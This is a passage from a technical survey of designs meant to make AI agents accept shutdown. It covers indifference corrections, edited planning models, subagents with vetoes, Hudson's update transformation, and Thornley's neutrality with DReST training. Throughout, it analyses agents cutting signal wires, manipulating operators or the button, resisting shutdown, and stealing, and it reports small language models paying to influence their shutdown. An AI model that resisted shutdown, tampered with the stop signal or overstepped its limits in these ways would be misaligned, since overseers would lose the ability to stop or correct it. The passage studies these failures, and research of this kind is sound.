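It is not enough for a designer to check that no policy changes the probability of E, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and by default the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

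The stop button has the same weakness. Suppose an arm presses the button if a fair coin lands heads, and the agent can make the arm press on tails instead. The probability of a press is 1/2 either way, so Theorem 13 applies, and the agent switches the arm to tails under both deleted beliefs and a constant payoff.

The designer should therefore list the policies that could make E more likely in some outcomes than in others, and compare the probability of E across the outcomes the agent cares about. Suppose half the shifts at the pumping station are busy and half are quiet. If the service is skipped, pumping is worth 151 on a busy shift and 51 on a quiet one, so the average is still 101.

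| Policy | Signal if busy | Signal if quiet | Signal overall | Value given no signal | Value with the random event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 101 | 101 |
| Cut the wire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 | 101 |
| Set off the signal on quiet shifts | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 151 | 101 |
| Get operators to hold stop drills only on quiet shifts | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 106.6 | 101 |

The last policy leaves the overall probability at 0.1, so checking only that number would miss it. The agent still gains 5.6 by its own calculation, because more of the futures it ignores are now quiet. A designer who uses a constant payoff also has to monitor the overall probability, since an agent with that payoff may have a reason to cut the wire. The last column assumes that the random event blocks signals independently of everything else, which the designer also has to check.

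Armstrong's 2010 report suggests a further test for designers who have a rough, readable version of the agent's utility function. They can take any set of situations they can distinguish before the random event and check that the agent values it equally whether or not the signal gets through.

These checks cover only the policies and situations the designer thinks of. In 2015 Armstrong proposed a more general condition for agents that learn their values: given any fact, no action may change what the agent expects its values to become. But Armstrong wasn't sure how to build such an agent, or whether the condition was too strong to be useful. It is especially hard for a stop button to pass these checks because the operators use their judgment about when to press it. If they are more likely to stop a station that is performing badly, almost any action that affects the station's performance also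 changes when the signal comes. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

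## Planning in an altered model of the world

A designer can also change the model the agent plans with, without changing its beliefs or values. The agent uses what it learns to keep one model of the world as accurate as it can, and plans with a copy that differs only in how it treats the stop signal.

Holtman introduces such edits with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds up the numbers. In the edited game, the red die has a six on every side and everything else stays the same. The edited score is higher than the real one in five games out of six, because the real red die lands on six only once in six throws. We can calculate this without believing that anyone has loaded the real die. In the same way, an agent can plan as if there will be no signal without believing that there won't be one.

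### Conditioning and intervening

The designer can put "no press" into the planning model in two ways. *Conditioning* keeps only the possibilities in which nobody presses the button and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. An *intervention*, written do(no press), sets the button to "not pressed" and cuts its links to whatever normally causes a press.

Take the coin that is worth 10 on heads, and the arm that presses the button on tails. The coin C influences the button B through the arm, so the model multiplies two factors:

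P(C and B) = P(C) × P(B | C).

Conditioning uses both factors, which is why the probability of heads rose from 0.5 to 1. The intervention deletes the second factor, because the button no longer depends on the coin:

P(heads | do(no press)) = P(heads) = 0.5.

The arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

| | Value given no press | Value under do(no press) |
|---|---|---|
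| Watch | 5 | 5 |
| Arm presses on tails | 10 | 5 |
| Arm presses on heads | 0 | 5 |

The agent won't give up anything to build the first arm or to remove the second. The intervention also doesn't change the probabilities of earlier events. Under do(no signal), the probability of a cracked pipe stays at 10% instead of falling to about 1.1%, because cutting the link between the crack and the signal doesn't change how often pipes crack.

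Unlike conditioning, the intervention doesn't divide by the probability of no press. If an arm were certain to press the button, conditioning on no press would give 0/0, but the intervention would still give an answer, provided the model specifies what happens when the button isn't pressed.

Armstrong's random event on the wire also made the arm worth 5, but it needed a physical device that the agent couldn't tamper with. An edited model doesn't need such a device, but it does need a variable that really corresponds to the button. That variable is easy to find in a diagram with two nodes and may be hard to find in a model that a machine has learned.

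An intervention doesn't get the valve serviced, however, because the agent still compares 100 with 101.

### Separate worlds for learning and planning

Holtman's agent keeps a record of its observations, and a learning system uses the record to predict each action's results. At every step, the agent builds a new planning world from its latest predictions and its reward function. The real agent also has two modes. In "go" mode it performs the best action from the planning world, and in "stop" mode it does nothing or follows a prepared shutdown routine.

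The mode switches to "stop" when the button is pressed, a time limit is reached, or the expected reward in the planning world exceeds some maximum. The last condition is there in case the agent suddenly becomes much more powerful. The planning world has no modes, so nothing in it stops the agent.

This edit differs slightly from do(no press), because people in the planning world can still press the button. In the coin example, the arm presses the button on tails, but the agent keeps running and collects 0, so the arm is again worth 5. Holtman draws a separate diagram for each world instead of using the do notation, which he thinks is poorly suited to edits this complex.

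Holtman argues that only the agent in the planning world has the reward function that the stop button might seem to obstruct. This answers the objection that a clever enough agent would remove the button to get its reward. If we insist on giving the real agent a reward function too, we can define one that awards 1 for each action its program prescribes and 0 for any other, and by that standard the agent is already perfectly rational. We could define such a function for any behaviour at all, so calling an agent rational doesn't show that it is safe or settle whether it will remove the button.

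The agent can still have an indirect reason to block the button. Suppose it wants paperclips and considers threatening people to make them help produce some. The people in the planning world think as real people do, so they expect the button to work and will probably resist the threat while they can reach the button. The agent may therefore plan to block the button first. Holtman's main safeguard is that people should watch for attempts to block the button and press it before the agent gets there. If the agent predicts that they will always press it in time, it has no reason to try.

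Thornley adds that an agent that plans as though nothing will stop it has no reason to preserve its ability to respond to a stop command. It will also invest for a future it probably won't have. Suppose overhauling the pumps costs 10 now and returns 50 later, and a stop signal is 99% likely to arrive in between. The true expected gain is 0.01 × 50 − 10 = −9.5, but in the planning world it is 50 − 10 = 40, so the agent overhauls the pumps.

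### Two planners with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell's online post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* uses two interventions, one for each of the AI's two *subagents*, which are planners with their own utility functions. One subagent maximises U_N, for normal operation, under do(not pressed), and the other maximises U_S, for shutdown, under do(pressed). The AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing, unless both subagents agree on another.

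Suppose the default at the pumping station is to leave the pumps off and the valve unserviced. This is worth 0 to the first subagent and −10 to the second, because an idle station leaks a little.

| | First subagent, do(no signal) | Second subagent, do(signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 100 | 0 |
| Skip | 101 | −1,000 |
| Default | 0 | −10 |

The second subagent vetoes skipping, and both subagents prefer servicing the valve to the default, so the AI services it. Soares and colleagues' agent skipped the servicing because the correction to its utility offset its loss from the flood, but the second subagent gets no such correction.

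The AI should also respond when the signal comes. Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to agree in advance that the second takes full control if there is a signal and the first does if there isn't. Each plans as if its own outcome were certain, so each thinks it is giving up nothing.

They are less sure that the AI won't manipulate the button, partly because bets with outside agents might give it a reason to. A commenter thought the subagents might agree to manipulate it even without such bets. Three situations might be equally likely. In the first, somebody presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second.

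If the subagents conditioned on whether the button is pressed, they would agree to leave it unpressed in the third situation. The first would then expect (0 + 6)/2 = 3 given no press, instead of 0, and the second would expect 0 given a press, instead of (0 − 6)/2 = −3. But because they intervene instead, all three situations stay equally likely, so the first expects 2 and the second −2 whatever they plan to do with the button. The reply in the comments made the same point without numbers, saying that nothing the subagents do can influence the button in the models they use to decide.

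One of two worries Thornley raised in the comments is that each subagent has to be very mistaken about the probability of a shutdown. At the station, the signal has a probability of 0.1, but one subagent plans as if it were 0 and the other as if it were 1. If the button can be pressed at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add a subagent for each moment when the first press might come, and each is certain that it will come at that moment. Thornley suspected that designers would find it hard to keep the subagents so mistaken, and that the mistake might distort their other beliefs.

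The reply simply agreed. An answer to another commenter offers a partial defence by comparing the subagents to any agent that follows causal decision theory. Such an agent also plans by intervening on its model, so it acts as though it believed the edited model instead of its real one. If the edit really stays inside the planning, it shouldn't spread to the subagents' other beliefs. They would still act on the mistake, though, and the answer includes a caveat that it is incomplete.

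The other worry is that the veto will rule out long-term investment. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 10 at every later step. A subagent that is certain of a shutdown at the second step expects the cost but no returns, so it prefers the default and vetoes the investment. The reply was that U_S may not depend on these numbers, so the second subagent may not mind the cost.

This makes the design depend heavily on U_S. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if U_S rates nothing above the default, the second subagent will veto everything and the AI will never work. They would like to give the first subagent most of the bargaining power, but a commenter doubted that they could, since any subagent with a veto can threaten to use it unless it gets an equal share. The balance the subagents reach largely replaces a probability that the button will be pressed, much like the fixed weights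 of 0.75 and 0.25 in the wiki article on Armstrong's method. Neither subagent has a reason to protect the button, since both plan as though its state were already settled.

### Scoring actions as if the agent refused updates

Hudson's design covers *updates* in general, meaning changes that people make to an agent's goal through proper channels. A shutdown counts as an update to the goal of shutting down immediately. The design first lets the agent refuse any update for free, so that every action includes a choice between accepting and refusing. It then rewards each action in three steps:

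1. Predict how much reward the action would lead to in the long run, under the original goal, if the agent refused updates.
2. Give the agent that amount immediately, whether it refuses or accepts.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.

The agent cares only about this immediate reward. Suppose that at the pumping station it can give up 1 unit of reward to cut the signal wire, and that it skips the service in every case.

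| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire, refuse | 101 | 101 |
| Leave the wire, accept | −9.1 | 101 + δ |
| Cut the wire, refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Cut the wire, accept | 100 | 100 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent leaves the wire alone only because refusing the signal is easier than cutting the wire. With the transformed goal, it leaves the wire alone and accepts the signal. It gets a bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. The bonus can be any positive amount, because the agent earns it just as easily with the wire intact as with the wire cut.

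Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if proper updates were guaranteed to have no effect. He proves in Theorem 1 that the transformed goal is corrigible for every original goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake. This holds because the score is already calculated as if the agent refuses updates, so it doesn't matter whether they would have worked. The theorem also guarantees that the agent performs as well as it would with the original goal until the first update request, provided that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal it has.

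The predictions can be accurate only if the agent has some experience of refusing. An agent that always accepts stops getting that experience, so Hudson suggests having it really refuse on rare occasions.

To test the design, Hudson put two shutdown tiles on the way to the goal in the grid world, and each shut the agent down 90% of the time. One sent proper requests, which most of the agents could refuse, and the other sent improper ones. A separate button disabled each tile. The agents were supposed to disable the improper tile and accept requests from the proper one. Over 64 training runs with both tiles active, they treated the proper tile as follows:

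| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| Ordinary goal | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |

Since requests came only 90% of the time, 89% is close to the maximum. The agents that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile instead, which supports letting agents refuse without penalty. The agents with a large reward for shutting down didn't learn to go back and forth over the tile to trigger a request, although that would have earned them the most reward. So these runs show less about agents that seek shutdown than the theory does.

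In a second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted 98% of updates, and agents with a large reward for being updated accepted 96%. Where fruit was scarce, they accepted 95% and 74%, respectively. Agents that couldn't refuse updates mostly avoided the fruit that triggered them.

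The transformation doesn't make the agent service the valve, because an agent that refuses the shutdown signal never has to close the valve. Hudson says the transformation covers only whether the agent shuts down when asked, and that the designers have to build safe shutdown into the original goal. At the station, they could reward the agent directly for servicing the valve.

### Ignoring the odds of being stopped

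Thornley's design changes the agent's preferences to change how it treats probabilities. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). He says the agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first over the second. An agent without a preference chooses at random.

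Thornley's agent doesn't value short and long trajectories equally. If it did, adding a paperclip to one would make the agent prefer it, but in his design no improvement to either creates a preference between them. He compares the agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

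If a shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley argues that a competent agent likewise won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. He proves that an agent with POST-style preferences that follows this rule will be *neutral*, meaning it never gives up anything to make one trajectory length more likely than another.

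For example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. If it allows the shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short life (probability 0.9) or 3 in a long one (0.1). If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip for each length of life, so 0 in a short life (0.1) or 2 in a long one (0.9). An ordinary agent resists, because it expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from allowing the shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows the shutdown because that makes more paperclips in both a short life (1 rather than 0) and a long one (3 rather than 2).

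Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for short lives and another for long ones. With further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, which covers these cases too. Let u(X, l) be the expected utility of option X if the agent's life has length l. An ordinary agent maximises the sum over lengths of

P(l | X) × u(X, l),

while an agent with Neutrality+ leaves out the probability and maximises the sum of u(X, l). The designers can scale the utilities for each length, which has the same effect as giving the lengths fixed probabilities. So the agent acts as if it can't affect when it is stopped.

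That is quite different from acting as if it won't be stopped. Suppose the designers choose scales that match the real probabilities at the pumping station, 0.9 for no signal and 0.1 for a signal. Servicing is then worth 90 and skipping −9.1, so the agent services the valve. It won't give up any value to cut the wire, because its weight for the signal stays at 0.1 whether or not the wire is intact. The weight also stays the same if the signal becomes more likely during the shift, unless the designers change the scales.

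Thornley also stresses that the agent can have accurate beliefs about its influence over shutdown, even though it ignores those probabilities when it chooses. He warns that an agent certain that shutdown was impossible might change its other beliefs to fit, for instance by inventing new laws of physics. Because "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal, the agent can still protect itself from accidents. A neutral robot will wait for a gap in the traffic, since being hit by a car lowers the value of a life without changing its length, which is defined by the signal.

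But ignoring these probabilities can make the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent that earns money for its user can either work or steal. Working brings in $1 and carries a 1% chance of early shutdown, while stealing brings in $2 and carries a 99% chance. If the agent isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Working therefore brings in 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = $100 on average, and stealing brings in 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = $3. But stealing brings in a dollar more than working whether or not the agent is shut down early, so an agent that ignores the probabilities steals.

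Because the agent conditions on each length of life, it may also manage the news, as Soares and colleagues' agent did with the coin and the arm. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a long life will earn an extra $3, and the agent can build a robot that makes a long life more likely only if it will. In Thornley's numbers, the robot raises the expected earnings of a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves those of a short life at $2. If the agent values a dollar equally in both lives, it will pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, whichever life it gets. Thornley replies that people can make such schemes expensive, and that the agent will choose the cheapest version, which will probably be easy to spot.

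Hudson objects that outcomes in a very unlikely length of life can dominate the agent's choices. This happens in one of Thornley's own cases, where the paperclip agent would take surviving after resistance as evidence that it is powerful, and would then expect 10 paperclips from a long life instead of 2. With equal weights, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent will hardly resist. In his example, such slight resistance raises its chance of a long life only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This answer seems to rely on the agent reasoning in this way, but Thornley also expects the problem to shrink as the agent learns how powerful it is.

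### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's design comes with a training method called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times and gets less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length it has already chosen. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary the length by choosing at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used it to train simple agents in small grid worlds. In the version that Thorstad describes, the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The researchers score the agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is how evenly the agent spreads its choices across the possible lengths of life, measured by their entropy. With two possible lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a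 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a life of the length it chose.

The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, which Thornley and colleagues call initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then applied the method to larger neural networks and to language models. The neural networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness, depending on the learning algorithm, than networks trained with a more conventional reward.

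The language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training, they faced a new kind of task, in which they could pay to influence when their shutdown came. The results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* compare them with models that had not had DReST training:

| | Without DReST | With DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 |
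| Llama: average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Qwen: share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Llama: share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.53 | 0.00 |

These results depend on how the models choose between options. Qwen almost never gives something up to influence its shutdown if it always takes its most likely option, but it does so about 30% of the time if it picks options at random according to their probabilities. A neutral agent should never do so. Both models are also small by 2026 standards.

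### The price in performance

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off having kept the money, whether or not they go to jail. This person overlooks the fact that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's grid world, a life lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained with DReST presses it only some of the time, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects as many coins as it can in whichever life it has. Thorstad adds that the loss can be made as large as we like by adding coins that only a longer life can reach. He also notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the gap between their measure and the total number of coins.

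Thornley discusses a similar argument, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not someone smashes the windshield, you would rather keep the $10, but paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. You should pay because you prefer an intact windshield without the $10 to a smashed one with it. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

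This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but it doesn't help the user, who does prefer the long life in which the agent earns another $100. The same choice comes up in the other designs.

| | Valve | Pays for a device that manages the news | Work or steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman's planner | Skips | No | Steals |
| Two subagents | Services | No | Depends on U_S |
| Hudson's transformed goal | Skips | No | Steals |
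| Neutrality+ | Services | Yes, if it is cheap | Steals |

Holtman's planner and Hudson's agent both choose as though they will carry on after being caught, so they compare $102 with $101. Hudson's performance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares the agent with one that can refuse updates, and only up to the first request. People often control an agent by stopping it when it misbehaves, but this threat won't deter an agent that plans without considering how its actions affect whether it is stopped.

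Thornley answers that the agent doesn't resist, so people can stop it, retrain it to dislike stealing, and try again. That is reasonable if each mistake does little harm and people notice it. Thorstad argues that people need better evidence of how often agents would otherwise resist before they can tell whether the benefit outweighs the harm, but he doesn't claim that the harm is always too great.

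## What the agent believes if the event happens anyway

Once the signal arrives, an agent with deleted beliefs has undefined expected values. A designer can prevent this by giving the agent beliefs to use only if the signal arrives.

Those beliefs can change what the agent does. In the cracked pipe example, the probability of a crack is about 1.1% without a signal and 0.09/0.1 = 90% with one. Suppose that after a signal the agent can close off the pipe at a cost of 50, and that a cracked pipe will otherwise burst and cost 200. If the agent uses 90%, it expects to lose 180 by leaving the pipe open, so it closes the pipe off. If it uses 1.1%, it expects to lose only about 2.2, so it leaves the pipe open.

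Once the agent assigns probability zero to the signal, its unconditional probabilities are consistent with either figure. Four mathematical tools let a designer specify which figure the agent should use.

### Conditional probability as the starting point

A *Popper function*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assigns a number P(A | B) directly to each pair of propositions, without any division. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, give four axioms:

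1. P(A | A) = 1.
2. Unless P(not A | A) = 1, the numbers P(· | A) obey the ordinary rules of probability for finitely many events.
3. P(A and B | D) = P(A | D) × P(B | A and D).
4. If P(A | B) = P(B | A) = 1, then P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every D.

The exception in axiom 2 is for contradictions. Everything has probability 1 given a contradiction. We get the agent's unconditional probabilities by conditioning on something that is true in every case.

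At the pumping station, the designer can set P(signal) = 0 and P(crack | signal) = 0.9. The axioms would also allow P(crack | signal) = 0.011. They require that, given a signal, the agent is certain of the signal and its probabilities for "cracked" and "sound" add up to 1, but they don't determine either of those two probabilities.

A *conditional probability system* contains one probability measure for each event the agent may learn. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three axioms, which he credits mostly to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Every event has probability 1 given itself, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and the measures obey a chain rule:

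P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U), whenever V is part of X and X is part of U.

The chain rule saves the designer work. Suppose that, given a signal, the probability is 0.72 for a crack with a visible leak, 0.18 for a crack without one, and 0.1 for a sound pipe. If the signal comes and the agent sees no leak, the rule requires

0.18 = P(crack | signal and no leak) × 0.28,

so the probability of a crack is about 0.64. The designer has to specify the beliefs given a signal only once, and the rule extends them to anything else the agent learns, unless that also had probability zero.

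If an agent can condition on an event, a Popper function must also let it condition on any larger event that contains the first. A conditional probability system need not, and Halpern shows how this can allow inconsistent odds. Suppose there are four possible faults and each alarm narrows them down to two. A designer decides that faults 1 and 2 are equally likely after one alarm, and faults 3 and 4 are equally likely after another. After a third alarm, fault 3 is twice as likely as fault 1. These odds imply that fault 4 is twice as likely as fault 2, but the designer makes fault 2 twice as likely as fault 4 after the fourth alarm. This doesn't violate the chain rule, because no alarm's pair of faults contains another pair. It would violate the rule if the agent also had to have beliefs about all four faults together, as a Popper function requires.

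The game theorist Roger Myerson brought these systems into game theory. *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) explains that he obtained them as limits of ordinary beliefs that rule nothing out. For example, we can give the signal a probability of 1/10, then 1/100, then 1/1,000, and so on, while keeping the probability of a crack given a signal at 90%. In the limit, the signal has probability zero, but the probability of a crack given a signal is still 90%. If we keep that conditional probability at 1.1% instead, we get the same unconditional probabilities in the limit but different beliefs about what a signal means.

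### Layers of belief

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) gives the agent an ordered list of probability measures, called a *lexicographic probability system*. The agent compares two options by their expected utility under the first measure. If they tie, it compares them under the second, and so on down the list.

The example is a die that could conceivably land on an edge. The first measure gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. One bet pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or on any edge, and the other pays v if it lands on face 1. If v is $1, the bets tie under the first measure, and the agent prefers the one that also pays on an edge. If v is even a cent higher, the agent prefers the bet on face 1.

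At the pumping station, the first measure covers shifts without a signal and the second covers shifts with one.

| | First measure: no signal | Second measure: signal |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 100 | 0 |
| Skip | 101 | −1,000 |
| Skip, if the time saved is worth nothing | 100 | −1,000 |

The agent skips the service because 101 is more than 100 under the first measure, so the second measure doesn't affect the choice. It would still skip if a flood lost a billion units, or if skipping gained only a thousandth of a unit. If the time saved were worth nothing, both options would be worth 100 under the first measure, and the agent would service the valve because 0 is better than −1,000 under the second.

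An agent with layered beliefs can therefore break ties and has a basis for acting after a signal, but it will never give up anything to prepare for the signal.

Blume and colleagues had to weaken a standard axiom of expected utility, the *Archimedean axiom*. It requires that if an agent prefers x to y and y to z, then some gamble between x and z is worse than y. Let x be a shift worth 101 without a signal and 0 with one, y a shift worth 100 and 0, and z a shift worth 100 and −1,000. The layered agent prefers x to y and y to z. But any gamble between x and z with some chance of x is worth more than 100 under the first measure, so the agent prefers it to y. It would accept an almost certain flood if a signal came, in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of one more unit of pumping.

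When the agent observes something, it discards every measure that gave the observation probability zero and conditions the others on it. After a signal, only the second measure remains. With the earlier figures for an agent that has serviced the valve, stopping is then worth 0 and ignoring the signal is worth −2,000, instead of both being undefined. These figures assume that the agent's utilities reward stopping. An agent that cares only about pumping would use the same accurate beliefs to keep the pumps running.

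An agent may be able to leave some decisions until a signal comes. Hammond describes a decision that has probability zero of coming up, in which the agent would choose between payoffs of 2 and 0. If the decision doesn't come up, the agent receives 1. Planning in advance to take 0 therefore has the same expected payoff as planning to take 2. Hammond says that a single agent could leave such a decision out of its plans and make it only if it comes up, although this doesn't work in games, where players have to predict one another's responses. The pumping station's agent could wait in this way to decide about the cracked pipe, but it has to service the valve before the signal comes.

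### Infinitesimal probabilities

An *infinitesimal* is a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Hammond recommends the simplest number system that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal, ε. Its members are fractions with polynomials in ε above and below the line, and we can add, multiply and divide them as usual. If the designer gives the signal probability ε, the denominator is no longer zero:

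P(crack | signal) = 0.9ε/ε = 0.9.

Servicing the valve is worth (1 − ε) × 100, and skipping is worth (1 − ε) × 101 − 1,000ε. Skipping is therefore better by

1 − 1,001ε.

An ordinary planner services the valve when the probability is above 1/1001. Every infinitesimal is below that threshold, so this agent skips servicing. If servicing is free, skipping is worse by 1,000ε, so the agent services the valve. It would give up at most an infinitesimal amount of pumping to have the valve serviced.

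Here are the results for all four tools, if the agent with a Popper function or a conditional probability system plans with its unconditional probabilities:

| | Probability of a signal | Crack, given a signal | Service costs 1 | Service is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper function | 0 | 0.9 | Skip | Either |
| Conditional probability system | 0 | 0.9 | Skip | Either |
| Lexicographic system | 0, then 1 | 0.9 | Skip | Service |
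| Infinitesimal probability | ε | 0.9 | Skip | Service |

All four agents have the same information about the pipe, so the last column differs because of how they choose. Blume and colleagues designed their system so that an agent that gives every state positive probability in some layer never chooses a weakly dominated option (one that is never better than an alternative and sometimes worse). They point out that Myerson's preferences lack this property.

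### When the tools are equivalent

The tools correspond most closely when there are only finitely many possible states of the world. Halpern proves that, in this case, each Popper function matches exactly one layered list in which every measure gives positive probability only to states that all earlier measures give probability 0 (Theorem 3.1). To find the list, we take the smallest event with probability 1, then the smallest event with probability 1 given that the first does not happen, and so on. At the pumping station, this gives "no signal" and then "signal". Hammond proves the same kind of equivalence for conditional probability systems that allow conditioning on every possible event.

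Lists with overlapping measures can represent some preferences that no Popper function can. Suppose a coin is fair under the first measure and certain to land heads under the second. The agent prefers a prize on heads to the same prize on tails, but prefers the prize on tails if it is any larger. Infinitesimal probabilities can also represent these preferences, by making heads infinitesimally more likely than tails. With finitely many states, layered lists and infinitesimal probabilities represent exactly the same preferences between gambles with real-numbered payoffs (Theorem 4.5).

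The match can fail with infinitely many states. Suppose the station runs forever and a signal could come in any minute, with no minute more likely than another. For any n minutes, a Popper function can give each a probability of 1/n, given that the signal comes in one of them. But a layered list would need a measure that gives every minute the same positive probability. If that probability were more than 1/1,000, 1,000 minutes would together have a probability above 1, and the same problem arises for any other positive number. Infinitesimals work because every minute can have probability ε. Halpern credits the underlying example, which uses whole numbers, to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker.

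Such cases violate *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Each minute has probability zero given that the signal comes in some minute, but those zeros don't add up to 1. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that Popper functions and layered lists match again if both obey the rule. Even then, infinitesimal probabilities are more general than layered lists.

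| | Finitely many states | Infinitely many states |
|---|---|---|
| Popper functions and lists without overlap | Equivalent | Equivalent with countable additivity, otherwise not |
| Layered lists and infinitesimal probabilities | Same preferences | Infinitesimals are more general |
| Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities | Same conditional probabilities, after rounding | Same conditional probabilities, after rounding |

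There is some disagreement about how much the rounding matters. Brickhill and Horsten study a particular kind of infinitesimal probability that is *regular*, meaning that only the impossible event has probability zero. They show that each of these functions is infinitesimally close to a Popper function, and that each Popper function is infinitesimally close to one of them. They also order the infinitesimal values lexicographically on infinite spaces, and conclude that the infinitesimal, Popper and lexicographic approaches are "in a good sense interchangeable".

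Halpern had objected to a similar conclusion by the philosopher Vann McGee, pointing out that if heads has probability 1/2 + ε, the agent prefers a prize on heads to the same prize on tails, but after rounding it has no preference. Brickhill and Horsten's closeness is enough to describe what the agent believes after a signal. But before the signal, the agent's beliefs about it affect only choices between otherwise tied options, which is exactly where rounding matters.

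### Zero denominators in the correction term

Changing the agent's values lets it keep an ordinary probability for the signal, but may not avoid these problems. Soares and colleagues add a correction to the agent's utility, f(a) = N(a) − S(a), where N(a) is an expectation conditional on no press and S(a) is an expectation conditional on a press. The agent may be able to make either condition impossible.

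Suppose the agent cuts the signal wire, which makes a signal impossible. S(cut) is then 0/0, and so f(cut) is undefined. The value of the act is

1 × N(cut) + 0 × (S(cut) + f(cut)).

The second term is multiplied by a probability of zero, so we can drop it, but a program that calculates S(cut) first may stop with an error. A Popper function would supply a value for S(cut), and any finite value would do.

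The reverse case is more serious. If the agent builds an arm that is certain to press the button, N(arm) is 0/0, and the value of the act is

0 × N(arm) + 1 × (S(arm) + N(arm) − S(arm)) = N(arm).

So the value of building the arm depends entirely on what the agent expects if the button isn't pressed, even though the agent knows the arm will press it. If the designer's Popper function sets N(arm) to 1,000, the agent will go to great lengths to build the arm. If the arm works, no observation will ever show that this figure was wrong.

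Armstrong suggested that a coin toss in a chaotic environment could replace the quantum measurement, to keep his correction defined. His later design, which puts the random event on the wire, uses the expected value of U_N given that somebody presses the button and the wire blocks the signal. This expected value is undefined if the agent makes it impossible for anyone to press the button.

One repair is to have the agent shut down if somebody presses the button and the wire is open, or if nobody presses it and the wire is blocked. If the wire is blocked with probability 0.001, independently of everything else, the probability of shutting down is always between 0.001 and 0.999. Neither shutting down nor staying on can then become impossible, though the agent will sometimes shut down when nobody has pressed the button.

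This repair avoids the zero denominator but has a worse side effect, which is that the agent again has a reason to build the arm. The agent now plans as though it will not shut down, which is almost the same as planning as though nobody will press the button. In the example where the coin is worth 10 on heads and the arm presses the button on tails, the probability that the coin lands heads and the agent keeps running is 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.4995. The probability that it lands tails and the agent keeps running is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. Given that the agent keeps running, the probability of heads is therefore 0.999, so the arm is worth 9.99, compared with 5 for watching.

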